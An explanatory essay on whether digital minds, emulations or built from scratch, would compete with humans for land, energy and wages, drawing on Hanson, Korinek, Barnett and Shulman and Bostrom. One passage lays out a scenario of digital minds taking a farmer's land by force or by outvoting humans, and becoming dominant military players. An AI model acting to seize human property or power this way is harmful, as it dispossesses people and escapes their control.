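# Would Digital Posthumans Compete with Biological Humans for Land, Energy and Resources?

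## What digital posthumans are, and what competing for resources means

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware, whether its makers copied it from a human brain or built it from scratch. A digital posthuman is a digital mind that descends from humans or succeeds them, and that has its own aims and interests. A software copy of a retired schoolteacher would qualify, and so would an artificial mind with no human original, provided that it is not merely someone's tool. Nobody has yet copied a human brain into software. Artificial minds are a less settled case. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, allow that some with morally important interests might already exist "to a very limited extent", though their argument concerns a future in which such minds are common.

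In that future, digital minds would share a finite planet with people who need food, land and air. Economists and philosophers have argued since at least the 1990s about whether the two would compete. The answer depends partly on what digital minds are made of, what they want, and what counts as losing a resource to someone else.

### Two routes to a digital mind

An emulation, or em, is a digital mind made by scanning a particular human brain and simulating it. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a technical programme for scanning the brain's structure in detail, turning the scan into a software model, and running the model on hardware so that it behaves essentially like the original. Present scanning methods destroy the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how technicians fix the tissue chemically after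 death, slice it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, image the sections under a microscope, and use software to trace the neurons and the synapses that join them.

The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, likened this to porting a program to a new computer. A programmer can port software without knowing how it works, so long as she understands the language it is written in. Engineers might likewise copy a mind while knowing very little about how brains produce thought. Sandberg and Bostrom make the same point as a hypothesis. It rests on an assumption they call scale separation, which is that there is a level between the atom and the whole brain below which finer detail stops affecting behaviour. They concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

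Neuroscience is a long way from testing this on a human. Zanichelli and colleagues report several complete wiring diagrams of the adult fruit fly brain, but no method has yet recorded single spikes from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The *Digital People FAQ*, part of a Cold Takes blog series on the long-run future, says there is no good way to forecast when neuroscientists will know enough to begin on people.

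The other route is to write or train a mind directly, without starting from a brain. The result may resemble a person closely or hardly at all, and outward resemblance is a poor guide to which. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely invent a plausible answer, because it never had the mechanism that produced the diary. An emulation of the diarist would have the memory or would report that it was missing.

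The two routes matter for resources because they lead to different motives. An em keeps the mental habits of the person whose brain was scanned. It no longer needs food, but it may still feel hungry, and Cold Takes describes virtual meals that would satisfy it. It would want company and something to do; Hanson expected that an upload (his word for an em) with no connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide. It would also care about the people its original cared about, at least at first, but Hanson argues that if ems can copy themselves, the ones most willing to work hard for little will multiply fastest. After many rounds of copying, the typical em may have values that few people hold now.

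A mind built from scratch has only the human traits its designers put in, or let in by accident. Shulman and Bostrom point out that such a mind could have a preference that takes no resources to satisfy, for instance that at least fourteen stars exist. It could also have goals that call for as much matter and energy as it can get, and it might or might not care about humans. An argument that depends on digital minds being indifferent to people therefore applies most directly to minds built from scratch, and needs an extra step before it applies to copies of human minds.

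Whether the result is conscious remains an open question with either route. The answer matters a great deal for who deserves the resources, but it makes no difference to most of the economics. Cold Takes argues that unconscious duplicates of today's people would still work productively and try to expand through space.

### What a digital mind still needs from the physical world

Every digital mind is a physical process in some machine. In *An Ecosystem for Emulated Minds*, an article for the Carboncopies Foundation, Michael Ulrich argues that emulated minds would not need breathable air, food or drinking water. They would still need electricity, materials to make hardware, a way to send signals, and surroundings that would not melt or crush a chip.

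Each of these items depends on an industry. Processors do the computation that makes up the thinking, and memory stores the state of the mind. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory capacity and the speed of the links between chips are now the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains, ahead of processing power. Chips run on electricity and turn it into heat, so they need cooling. In *The Age of Em*, a book-length forecast of a society of emulations, Hanson (2016) expects cooling pipes to fill about half the volume of an em city, and ems to spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting hardware. The hardware also needs buildings and land. Mines supply the metals, and factories turn them into chips. Because chips fail, a mind that intends to last needs ongoing repairs and replacements.

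People also use several items on this list, including land, electricity and metals. Digital minds wouldn't drink water, but they may need it for cooling. The pipes in Hanson's cities may carry ice slurry in and near-boiling water out. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," the economist Anton Korinek says in Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, and the basic economic function is the same.

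Digital minds would also help to produce what they use. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, the essay that the Cold Takes FAQ accompanies, divides the inputs to making computers into raw materials (mostly metal), research, manufacturing and energy, and argues that digital people could make all of them much cheaper and more plentiful. If so, each new mind would not necessarily leave less for everyone else. This argument applies better to manufactured goods such as solar panels than to the land they occupy.

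### Copying, speed, backups and virtual goods

Later arguments rely mostly on the fact that ems can be copied. A human population grows through births, and each child takes years to raise. A copy of a trained em starts with all the memories and skills of its original and can go to work at once, so Hanson reasoned in 1994 that the em population could grow as fast as factories turned out new brains and bodies, if someone paid the factories. A loan could cover the payment, and the copy could repay it from its wages. Growth could still be slower if the law forbids copying or few ems want copies of themselves, but biology would no longer limit it.

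A digital mind can also run faster or slower. Hanson estimates in *The Age of Em* that the cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed, from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. One em thinking a thousand times faster than a person would cost about as much to run as a thousand ems at human speed. The number of digital minds is therefore a poor guide to how many resources they use. A digital mind short of money can slow down to get by on less, which no human can do.

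Backups extend that option. Hanson expects ems to be able to afford an archive copy at least once every five minutes, as the em experiences time. If the hardware burns, someone can load the latest copy into a new machine. An archive needs storage but no running processors, so in principle a mind could stay archived through years of electricity shortage and resume when power became cheap, whereas a person cannot go a year without food.

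Virtual goods reduce the demand for physical ones. A digital mind that wants a house by the sea can have a simulated one, and Shulman and Bostrom argue that information technology and virtual goods tend to cost less than the equivalent housing and transport for humans. But simulated scenery and its inhabitants take computing power, and Hanson thinks intelligent background characters would usually cost too much. Some digital minds may also prefer robot bodies and the physical world, and Ulrich notes that they would then want roads and other infrastructure as well as electricity.

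### One field and three ways to lose it

A company that hosts digital minds might want to install solar panels across a flat, forty-hectare wheat field beside a high-voltage power line.

The field is a fixed factor, an input whose supply no investment can raise. The company can buy more panels and the farmer can buy a second combine harvester, but neither can increase the supply of flat, sunny ground. The sunlight is fixed too, and any that lands on a panel does not reach the wheat. A fixed factor does not always hold an economy back. According to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a talk on how economies change when machines can do human work, land was the bottleneck before the Industrial Revolution, and the lords who controlled it were the most powerful people. Machines then made it possible to produce a great deal without using much more land, so production depended less on land even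 though the amount of it had not changed.

Subsistence cost is the lowest income on which a given kind of mind can continue to exist. For a human, it covers food, water and shelter. For a digital mind, it covers server space, electricity and repairs. Cold Takes notes that digital people would have to pay server costs to keep existing after any initial contract ran out. As an invented example, suppose a human needs $6,000 a year and a digital mind needs $600. A job that pays $2,000 a year would support the digital mind but leave the human $4,000 short. The gap can widen if cheaper chips lower the digital mind's costs, or if solar farms replace enough wheat fields to raise the price of bread. How much power a digital mind would need is disputed.

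Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, puts the two ideas into one equation:

X_h + X_m = Y = F(A_h L_h, A_m L_m, T)

X_h is everything humans use in a year to maintain or improve themselves or to multiply, and X_m is the same for machines. Together they add up to total output, Y. Output depends on human labour L_h and machine labour L_m, each multiplied by its productivity A, and on T, a factor nobody can make more of, such as land or energy. More machines mean a larger X_m, but their labour also raises Y. Humans as a group end up with less only if the machines use more than they add to output. With T fixed, economists would ordinarily expect each extra machine to add less than the one before, which is why so much of the disagreement is about land and energy.

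The farmer could lose the field by being outbid. Suppose he rents it and can pay $300 per hectare from growing wheat, while the solar company offers $2,000. The landlord takes the better offer when the lease ends. Nobody has broken a law, and the landlord is richer, but the farmer has lost his living and people who live on wages pay slightly more for bread. If the farmer had owned the field, he would have collected the $2,000 himself. The company could make the same offer even if it were run entirely by digital copies of kind people who cared about the farmer.

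He could also be outvoted. Suppose he owns the field and turns down every offer, but the digital residents of the district have copied themselves until they hold most of the votes. The council they elect can tax the land at its value as a solar site, which would leave him with a bill his wheat income can't cover, or order him to sell at the price of wheat land. Shulman and Bostrom observe that ordinary democratic principles would entitle an enormous digital majority to political control, including control over the system of property rights. This outcome depends on whether the law has already given each copy a vote.

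In the last case, somebody takes the farmer's land by force. Machines fence off the field, cut the wheat and bolt down the panels, and when he calls the police, they cannot or will not come. Neither his savings nor his vote can help him. To do this, the digital minds need more force than the farmer's side has, and the willingness to use it. Cold Takes expects that digital people would become the dominant political and military players because of their numbers and speed. That could give them enough force, but it doesn't show that they would be willing to use it.

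Expropriation means taking a group's property without its consent or full payment. The machines that seize the field expropriate it, and so does the council that compels a sale at the price of wheat land. The company that outbids the farmer does not, even though he may end up equally poor. Protection against being outbid therefore differs from protection against expropriation. Shares in the solar company would make up for a lost lease, but they would be worth little if the minds behind the company could cancel them.

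Writers who agree on these basics still expect very different outcomes. Some think digital minds would seldom come into conflict with humans, because they would need little and could find plenty of it where people do not live. Others, including Matthew Barnett in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), see a risk that human wages would fall below the cost of staying alive, so that people who live by their work would lose out in the market. Hanson and others reply that humans who own land, shares or other capital could stop working and live well on a small part of a much larger economy. More pessimistic writers expect stronger digital minds to take what humans have, because nothing would oblige them to pay for it. Shulman and Bostrom examine at length the view that digital minds might have the stronger moral claim to scarce resources, because they could get far more well-being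 from those resources than humans could.

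## The view that digital minds need too little to come into conflict with humans

The most reassuring view is that digital minds would seldom want anything people have, because they would need very little and could find it in different places. This view starts from the fact that digital minds don't eat, while farming takes up more land than any other human activity.

Shulman and Bostrom think the hardware for a digital mind will probably come to cost far less than supporting a human brain and body. Digital minds are also unaffected by bad weather, pollution, disease and biological ageing, so they can avoid most of what people spend on heating and hospitals. Virtual travel saves energy too. Driving 100 km burns about seven litres of petrol, which holds roughly as much energy as a modern AI chip uses in four days.

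A digital mind's cost of living would also fall with the price of computers. In their 2008 roadmap for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that computing power per dollar was growing tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years, depending on the kind of computer. At that pace, the hardware for a given mind would cost a thousandth as much after 11 to 19 years, a faster fall in price than bread or bricks have ever had.

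Ulrich adds that a society living entirely in virtual environments would have little reason to alter the natural world, except to keep its machines safe. He expects emulated people to take their metals from asteroids and their power from solar arrays, and so avoid harming the Earth. That expectation depends on what they want as well as what they need, since a mind indifferent to people would mine wherever the ore was cheapest.

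### Hot cities near the sea

Hanson forecasts that ems would live where few people would want to. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he says ems would gather in a few very dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while". He expects the cities to be near the poles and the sea, where cooling is easier. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of *The Age of Em*, he speculates that the first might appear in Norway. The cities would be too hot for people, and space in them would be too valuable to use for human bodies.

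Fast minds would crowd together because of signal delay. Hanson expects ems typically to run at 1,000 times human speed, which would make every wait feel 1,000 times longer. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 km a second, so a message to a city 10,000 km away and its reply take 0.1 seconds in total. A person on a video call barely notices that delay, but to an em it would feel like 100 seconds. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, which would feel like about 43 minutes.

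For a conversation to feel as immediate to the em as the video call does to the person, the round trip can last no more than 0.1 milliseconds, so the other party must be within 10 km by fibre. At a million times human speed, the limit shrinks to 10 metres. Fast ems that work together would therefore pay high rents for space in the same city, and they would have little use for land in another country except as a source of power or metal.

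Slower minds have more choice about where to live. An em running at human speed could work with colleagues on another continent. Hanson expects ems to retire to slower speeds after a useful career that feels to them like perhaps a century. Retired ems could live wherever electricity was cheapest, which might be somewhere people already live.

The period Hanson means by "for a while" may also be short. He thinks the em era could last only a year or two by the human calendar, though an em running at 1,000 times human speed would experience a thousand years or more in that time. Reason quotes him as expecting that the economies descended from it "could fill the Earth within a few objective decades".

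### The footprint of one mind

A mind's footprint is the power, land and materials that keep it running. An adult who eats about 2,000 kilocalories a day runs on roughly 100 watts, but people also use energy to heat homes, drive cars and run factories. The world uses about 620 exajoules of primary energy a year (the energy in fuel and other sources before conversion into electricity or motion), or about 2.4 kilowatts for each of some 8 billion people. There is about 0.6 hectare of farmland per person, slightly less than a football pitch, and much of it is pasture.

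Estimating what a digital mind needs starts with how much computing it takes to think. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating this. One is to count the operations needed to model neurons and synapses well enough to match what the brain can do. Another is to take a part of the brain that software can already imitate, such as the retina, and scale up from the computing used to imitate it. He concludes that 10^15 arithmetic operations a second are more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and finds estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible. He warns that the experts he interviewed may have leaned towards low figures.

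Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, can perform about 10^15 low-precision operations a second at its peak and draws about 0.7 kilowatts. On Carlsmith's central estimate, one chip could therefore do the arithmetic of one mind on less than a third of the average person's energy use. When he wrote, the same job would have taken about ten of Nvidia's earlier V100 chips, which together drew about 3 kilowatts. The estimated power needed for a digital mind fell from above the human average to below it in a few years.

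Real machines need more than this. Software rarely uses more than about half of a chip's peak speed, and the rest of the server and its cooling roughly double the power. With both allowances, one mind would draw nearly 3 kilowatts, slightly more than the average person's total energy use. A gas-fired power station would need about twice that much primary energy to supply the electricity.

The saving in land is more robust. A solar farm yields about 10 watts per square metre of ground, averaged over day, night and the seasons. The bare chip would need 70 square metres of solar farm, and the chip with both allowances about 280, against 6,000 square metres of farmland for the average person. Most of that gap comes from how people choose to eat, since the average person eats meat, and someone living on bread from good wheat land could manage on a few hundred square metres.

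A human needs less power to stay alive than an H100 chip needs to run. The body runs on 100 watts and the brain on about 20, while the chip draws 700. Digital minds seem to need little energy today only when compared with everything else people use energy for. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. Each mind would then use 1/120 of the human's power, or 20 watts if the human uses 2.4 kilowatts. An H100 draws 35 times as much.

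An H100 chip sold for roughly $30,000 when it was new, or $6,000 a year spread over five years. That is ten times the cost of its electricity, which is about $600 a year at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. Cheaper chips would therefore lower a digital mind's subsistence cost far more than cheaper electricity would.

Virtual housing also requires computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating an environment convincing to all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations a second. They call this a minuscule fraction of what emulating a brain requires, which is true on their more detailed estimates of emulation. But if a mind needs 10^15 operations a second, as Carlsmith estimates, its environment could take half as much computing as the mind itself, though several minds could share one environment.

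Speed raises the footprint much further. Running costs rise roughly in proportion to speed, and Shulman and Bostrom expect them to rise more steeply near the limits of technology. Hanson's typical em, at 1,000 times human speed, would then draw 0.7 megawatts even on the bare-chip figure. It would experience a thousand years in each calendar year, but the power station would have to supply the electricity for that whole experience within the year.

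A million such ems in a city 10 km across would draw 0.7 terawatts, about a fifth of the electricity the world now generates. Each square metre of the city would give off about nine times as much heat as full midday sunlight delivers, which is why Hanson's cities need so much plumbing to cool them. Like human cities, such a city could depend on far more land than it occupies. It would cover less than 80 square kilometres, but solar farms to power it would cover about 70,000, roughly the area of the Republic of Ireland. Nuclear power would take far less land, and better chips would reduce the power needed.

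### Why copying a particular brain may cost more

Carlsmith's estimate is for a system that can do what a brain can do. It suits a mind built from scratch, whose designers can use any method that produces those abilities. An emulation has to reproduce a particular brain, and nobody knows how much biological detail that requires.

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute lists eleven levels of detail at which software could emulate a brain. Level 3 tracks only the average activity of groups of neurons, which takes about 10^15 operations a second. Level 4 represents every neuron's firing and every connection, which takes about 10^18. Level 5 divides the neurons into 10^15 compartments and calculates the electrical currents in each. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 1,000 operations per compartment for each of 10,000 time steps a second, for a total of 10^22 operations a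 second. Level 6 adds the chemistry inside the compartments, which raises the total to 10^25.

They describe these estimates as order-of-magnitude and "quite debatable". The inputs they list for level 4 multiply to 10^19, so 10^18 may be too low by a factor of ten. The table below converts the estimates into H100-class chips, without the allowances for servers, cooling and idle capacity.

| Basis of the estimate | Operations a second | Chips | Power | Solar farm needed |
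|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of Carlsmith's plausible range | 10^13 | 0.01 | 7 W | 0.7 m² |
| Carlsmith's central estimate; roadmap level 3 | 10^15 | 1 | 0.7 kW | 70 m² |
| High end of Carlsmith's plausible range | 10^17 | 100 | 70 kW | 0.7 hectare |
| Roadmap level 4 | 10^18 | 1,000 | 0.7 MW | 7 hectares |
| Roadmap level 5 | 10^22 | 10 million | 7 GW | 700 km² |
| Roadmap level 6 | 10^25 | 10 billion | 7 TW | 700,000 km² |

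At level 5, a single mind running at human speed would need the output of about seven large nuclear reactors. At level 6, it would need about twice the electricity the world now generates. In an informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap, the consensus appeared to be that emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. One participant, John Fiala, argued that anything less detailed than level 4 would probably fail to capture what makes one brain different from another.

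Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a level 4 emulation would also need 8,000 terabytes of memory. A thousand H100s could do the arithmetic, but they have only about 80 terabytes in total. Zanichelli and colleagues report that El Capitan, an American supercomputer, performs 1.74 × 10^18 operations a second and has 5,400 terabytes of fast memory. By these figures, it is fast enough to run one level 4 mind but can hold only about two-thirds of it. Sending the whole mind to another machine over a link carrying 100 gigabits a second would take a week.

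Simpler models of neurons might be enough for an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a comparison by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich of different ways to simulate a neuron's firing. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the currents through the cell's membrane, reproduces 19 features of real neurons and takes 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond. A simplified model that Izhikevich published in 2003 reproduces 21 features and takes 13 operations. It does not represent the underlying biophysics, so it would work for an emulation only if those details don't affect how the whole network behaves.

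Engineers can also reduce the computing needed by updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it, whereas ordinary simulations update everything roughly 10,000 times a second. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this could cut the computing by a factor of roughly 100 or more. A hundredfold reduction would lower the power a level 4 mind needs from 0.7 megawatts to 7 kilowatts, about three times the average person's energy use. The benefit shrinks when many neurons fire at once, and the method is hard to apply to models of continuous currents.

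### Landauer's limit

Physics sets a minimum on the energy cost of ordinary computing. Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961, states that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

E = k T ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, T is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased. An H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules for each arithmetic operation, about 240 million times as much. This ratio somewhat overstates the gap, because one arithmetic operation involves many smaller logical steps. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum.

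On that assumption, a mind that needs 10^15 operations a second could in principle run on 3 thousandths of a watt. A level 4 emulation would need 3 watts, and a level 5 emulation 29 kilowatts, about as much as twelve people use now. The level 5 calculation therefore requires reactors because of the current state of chip-making, not because of any law of physics. It is unclear how close engineers can get to the limit. A computer that avoided erasing information could in principle go below it, but nobody has built one that does useful work on anything like this scale.

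The limit also falls with temperature, but a site 30 degrees colder would lower it by only a tenth. Hanson's northern cities would benefit much more from having somewhere to release their heat.

Carlsmith uses the same principle to estimate the most computation a brain could be doing. A brain that runs on 20 watts at body temperature cannot erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each arithmetic operation takes at least one erasure, the brain's work should not require many more operations than that. He does not consider the argument conclusive, but it is part of why he thinks there is less than a 10 percent chance that matching the brain's abilities takes more than 10^21 operations a second. If he is right, most of the 10^25 operations a second at level 6 go to simulating chemistry on a machine badly suited to it, and a more efficient design could have the same abilities.

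The most extreme claim about small footprints would require nearly all of this possible improvement. Reason reports that Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, suggested that a computer of a few cubic metres could one day hold the minds of 10 billion people and cost a few hundred dollars to run. If each mind needed 10^15 operations a second and every operation erased 1,000 bits, the computer would draw 29 megawatts even at Landauer's limit, and all of that energy would have to leave those few cubic metres as heat.

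### How far emulation has got

Brain emulation is still too primitive to show which row of the table is right. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers can run models of a whole insect nervous system on a single graphics chip, and that one group used 14,000 chips for a simplified model on the scale of a human brain. At 0.7 kilowatts each, those chips would draw about 10 megawatts. The larger model is not an emulation, because nobody has the wiring diagram of a human brain that it would have to follow. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged in enough detail to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the brain, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its neurons.

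Zanichelli and colleagues also calculate what a human emulation would need on present hardware. Even with five compartments per neuron, they think it would take a cluster close in capability to xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 H100s when they made the comparison. Their models leave out long-term changes in the synapses, so the resulting minds could not form new memories. An emulation that could learn a job would need more hardware.

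Making the first emulation would also require an expensive brain scan. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, for mapping the wiring of a mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and having people check the results would add $7 billion to $21 billion. Automated checking has since become much better, and each original has to be scanned only once, however many copies are made. Each running copy has to pay for its own power and hardware. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation "likely a few decades away", which leaves time for power and hardware to become cheaper.

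The claim that digital minds need little is plausible for a mind built from scratch, which might already run on roughly the energy one person uses and much less land. For a copy of a human brain, the claim still depends on chips improving and on the brain's finer details turning out not to matter. The case is strongest for land. The forty-hectare wheat field in the earlier example is about 67 people's average share of farmland. Covered in solar panels, it would produce about 4 megawatts, enough for some 5,700 minds if each needed only the power for one chip, or about 1,400 with servers, cooling and idle capacity included.

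The company would need more than one field if there were enough minds. A small footprint per mind does not limit their number, because the less each mind needs, the less it costs to add another.

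## The view that digital minds would price humans out

According to the market argument, if a digital mind can do a person's job and costs little to create and run, investors will pay for more such minds as long as each one earns more than its upkeep. Even without theft or ill will, wages fall and land prices rise as these minds multiply, until people who depend on wages can no longer afford food and a home.

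### Korinek's absorption frontier

Korinek's equation divides a year's output between humans and machines, which both work with a fixed factor T. *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) adds a rule under which each population grows when its members absorb more than they need to subsist and shrinks when they absorb less. In later slides, Korinek uses the term "absorption frontier" for the set of all combinations of human and machine populations that such an economy can sustain.

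Whether machines leave room for more humans or fewer depends on what they produce compared with what they cost to run. In Korinek's simplest example, machines do the same work as people, and output is

Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

where α is the share of output that goes to whoever owns T, which we can take to be land. With s for subsistence cost, machines raise the largest human population that the economy can support only if

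(1 − α) × A_m / s_m > A_h / s_h

Each extra worker has less land to work with, and so adds less than the average worker produces. A machine therefore has to produce more per dollar of upkeep than a human does, and the required margin grows with land's share of income.

Suppose that land earns half of all output on an island (α = 0.5), and that the island supports a million people at $6,000 a year each. One more worker of ordinary ability would add only $3,000 a year to output. A machine with the same ability that cost $6,000 a year to run would use twice what it added, so the island could support fewer people. If the machine cost only $600 a year, it would leave $2,400 for the humans. If the islanders kept adding these cheaper machines until the last one added only the $600 it cost to run, the island would support about 2.8 million people and 22 million machines.

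The same island could also support a million people alongside 80 million machines, or 100 million machines and no people. In a competitive market, Korinek explains, the outcome depends on who owns the land. At the point with the most humans, the machines get only their upkeep, while people collect their own wages and all the rent. He says one could read this as humans owning the machines, or as machines that are "emancipated but broke". As machines acquire land, the economy moves along the frontier towards more machines and fewer people.

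Even at the point where humans do best, their wages are very low. A person on the island does the same work as a machine, so no employer would pay them more than the $600 a year that a machine costs. The other $5,400 that each islander lives on is rent from land. An islander with no claim on the land would earn a tenth of what it takes to stay alive, even though the economy supports nearly three times as many people as before.

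Machines could acquire land legally. Korinek suggests that they might accumulate more than people do because they are more productive or more patient. Emulations are less certain to be patient. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that interest rates would seem smaller to a fast emulation, which would have to wait what felt like centuries for a year's return. Machines would not need human customers, because they could sell electricity, chips and repairs to one another. Korinek rejects as a fallacy the idea that an economy needs people to provide demand.

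Korinek derives an "Iron Law" under which human wages and human numbers both shrink towards zero if machine productivity keeps growing. He allows three exceptions. Machines might never get property rights, which would keep the economy at the point with the most humans. They might not use any of the fixed inputs that go into human goods, though a solar farm on wheat land would already break that condition. Or they might depend on something that only human labour can provide.

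### The return of Malthus

The economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population grows until income per head falls back to subsistence. In an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), Korinek and the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz described how machines might revive this pattern. They credit the escape from it over the past two centuries to technology that improved faster than populations grew, and to people's choice to have fewer children.

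Machines could reverse this because they become cheaper to reproduce and better at work, while the biology that turns food and housing into new people hardly changes. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that machines would outcompete humans for resources in the long run unless someone took steps to prevent it.

In the early years, humanity as a whole would gain from trading with very productive partners, although workers without useful skills would already be losing income. Prices of everyday goods would rise only modestly, because people have little use for many of the scarce materials that machines need, such as silicon. Later, there would be enough machines to compete fiercely for land and energy, and people on ordinary incomes would have to cut back.

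The human population could then fall without a famine. Korinek and Stiglitz expect couples to have too few children to replace themselves, because they decide they cannot afford to give more children the space, education and prospects they want for them. The decline might look much like today's low birth rates, and few people would see machines as the cause.

The race might also begin among humans. If rich people could buy greater intelligence, they might become so much more productive than everyone else that Korinek and Stiglitz would treat them as a separate species. This scenario is closer to one in which digital posthumans descend from people, and it doesn't require machines to develop their own aims.

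Korinek and Stiglitz admit that following the scenario takes "a certain suspension of disbelief". They assume that humans do not or cannot own the machines, and they do not say when the scenario might happen. They also acknowledge that very capable machines might overcome each shortage as it arose, much as people have so far avoided running out of fossil fuels.

### What an emulation would earn

Hanson reached a similar result by asking when an upload would agree to be copied. His 1994 example is an uploaded contract lawyer. She would agree if the copy could repay the loan for its hardware and still earn enough for a life worth living. While lawyers' wages stay above that level, she keeps making copies. Wages for contract lawyers soon fall to the lowest amount that she, or any upload like her, will accept. Many of the earlier lawyers lose their jobs even though the total number of lawyers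 has risen, and a large fraction of those still working are copies of her.

io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* gives Hanson's breakdown of the wage that would result. It covers the cost of renting and running the hardware, a share of the cost of training, and whatever extra it takes to get two good ems to compete for the job. The training share could be tiny. If a legal education cost $500,000 and a million copies shared it, each would owe 50 cents.

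In a passage of *The Age of Em* quoted in economist Bryan Caplan's Econlib review, Hanson argues that talent would not protect anyone's pay, because copying would make the most skilled ems as plentiful as any others. He assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organised to avoid competing. A family of copies could agree to limit its numbers, but wages would still fall if one equally good rival refused to join.

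The price of hardware determines how much of this would reach human workers. An H100 chip costs about $6,600 a year including electricity, or 75 cents an hour. If one chip could run a mind, a mind that worked for eight hours and rested for sixteen would cost $2.26 per working hour. Hanson told io9 that most em workers would probably be copies that work for eight hours and then end. Those copies would cost 75 cents an hour. An emulation at level 4 of Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap would need a thousand chips and cost about $750 an hour, even if it never rested. Few people earn that much, so the first emulations might threaten only the best-paid professionals.

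Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models how cheaper computers affect wages and growth. While computers are expensive, they do few jobs, and human wages rise as the economy grows. Once machines are cheap enough to replace workers, investors buy them until a worker is worth no more than a machine, and wages fall about as fast as computer prices. If those prices halve every two years, a wage of $40,000 drops below $6,000 in under six years. With the parameter values Hanson chose, the world economy would double every 18 months during this period. Two centuries of rising wages are weak evidence against the argument, because the model also predicts that wages rise until shortly before they fall.

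### Barnett's equation

Barnett reaches the same conclusion with a standard equation from growth economics:

Y = A L^a K^b W^c, with a + b + c = 1

Output Y depends on the level of technology A, labour L, capital K and land W. Labour includes digital minds, which Barnett assumes can do every job a person can. Because the exponents add up to 1, doubling labour, capital and land together would double output, but the amount of land can't be doubled.

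In a competitive market, an employer pays a worker what one more worker would add to output, and a tenant pays for a hectare what one more hectare would add. Differentiating the equation gives both prices:

wage = aY/L and rent = cY/W

If labour and capital both grow n-fold while technology and land stay the same, output grows by a factor of n^(1−c), which is less than n, where c is land's share of output. The wage falls to n^(−c) times its original level, and the rent rises to n^(1−c) times its original level. The table shows the results when land earns a tenth of output (c = 0.1).

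| Growth in labour and capital | Wage | Rent per hectare | Land that a wage can rent | Rise in A that keeps wages level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 1/2 | × 501 | 1/1,000 | × 2 |
| Million-fold | 1/4 | × 251,000 | 1/1,000,000 | × 4 |
| Billion-fold | 1/8 | × 126 million | 1/1,000,000,000 | × 8 |

Better technology can restore the wage but not the amount of land a worker can rent with it. If A doubles during the thousandfold expansion, the wage returns to its original level, but rents also double, to about 1,000 times their old level. The wage divided by the rent is (a/c) × (W/L), which doesn't depend on A.

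Suppose a worker earns $40,000 a year and wheat land rents for $300 a hectare, so her wage could rent 133 hectares. After the expansion she earns $20,000 and a hectare rents for about $150,000. Her wage would then rent 0.13 hectares, less than a quarter of the farmland that now feeds the average person. Whether she could still eat depends on how much land her food needs. The equation has only one kind of product, so half the wage buys half as much of everything, including food. Real food takes more land than most goods, so its price would rise faster than theirs unless farmers learned to grow much more on each hectare.

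A thousandfold expansion of the workforce would take about 37 years if AI computing capacity doubled every two years. The world has about 3.5 billion workers, so the expansion would require some 3.5 trillion digital ones. At 10^15 operations a second each, they would need about 350,000 times the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, which *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts at roughly 10^22 operations a second. Digital workers would outnumber human ones only in the last 20 of the 37 years, when technology would have to improve by about 3.5 percent a year to keep wages level.

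Barnett thinks technology may well improve that fast for a time, and that wages could keep rising for many years after machines can do every job. But he argues that technology cannot improve forever. Even 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, each further increase in labour and capital lowers the wage. If all workers were human, wages would stop falling at human subsistence, because workers would die and labour would become scarcer. Digital minds that can live on less would keep working, so the wage could fall until it only just paid for their energy.

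Wages could also crash sooner if digital minds multiplied faster than the factories, roads and railways they work with. If labour earned 60 percent of output (a = 0.6) and labour alone grew a thousandfold, the wage would fall by 94 percent. Barnett points out that digital minds could speed up construction and research, which would offset some of the fall.

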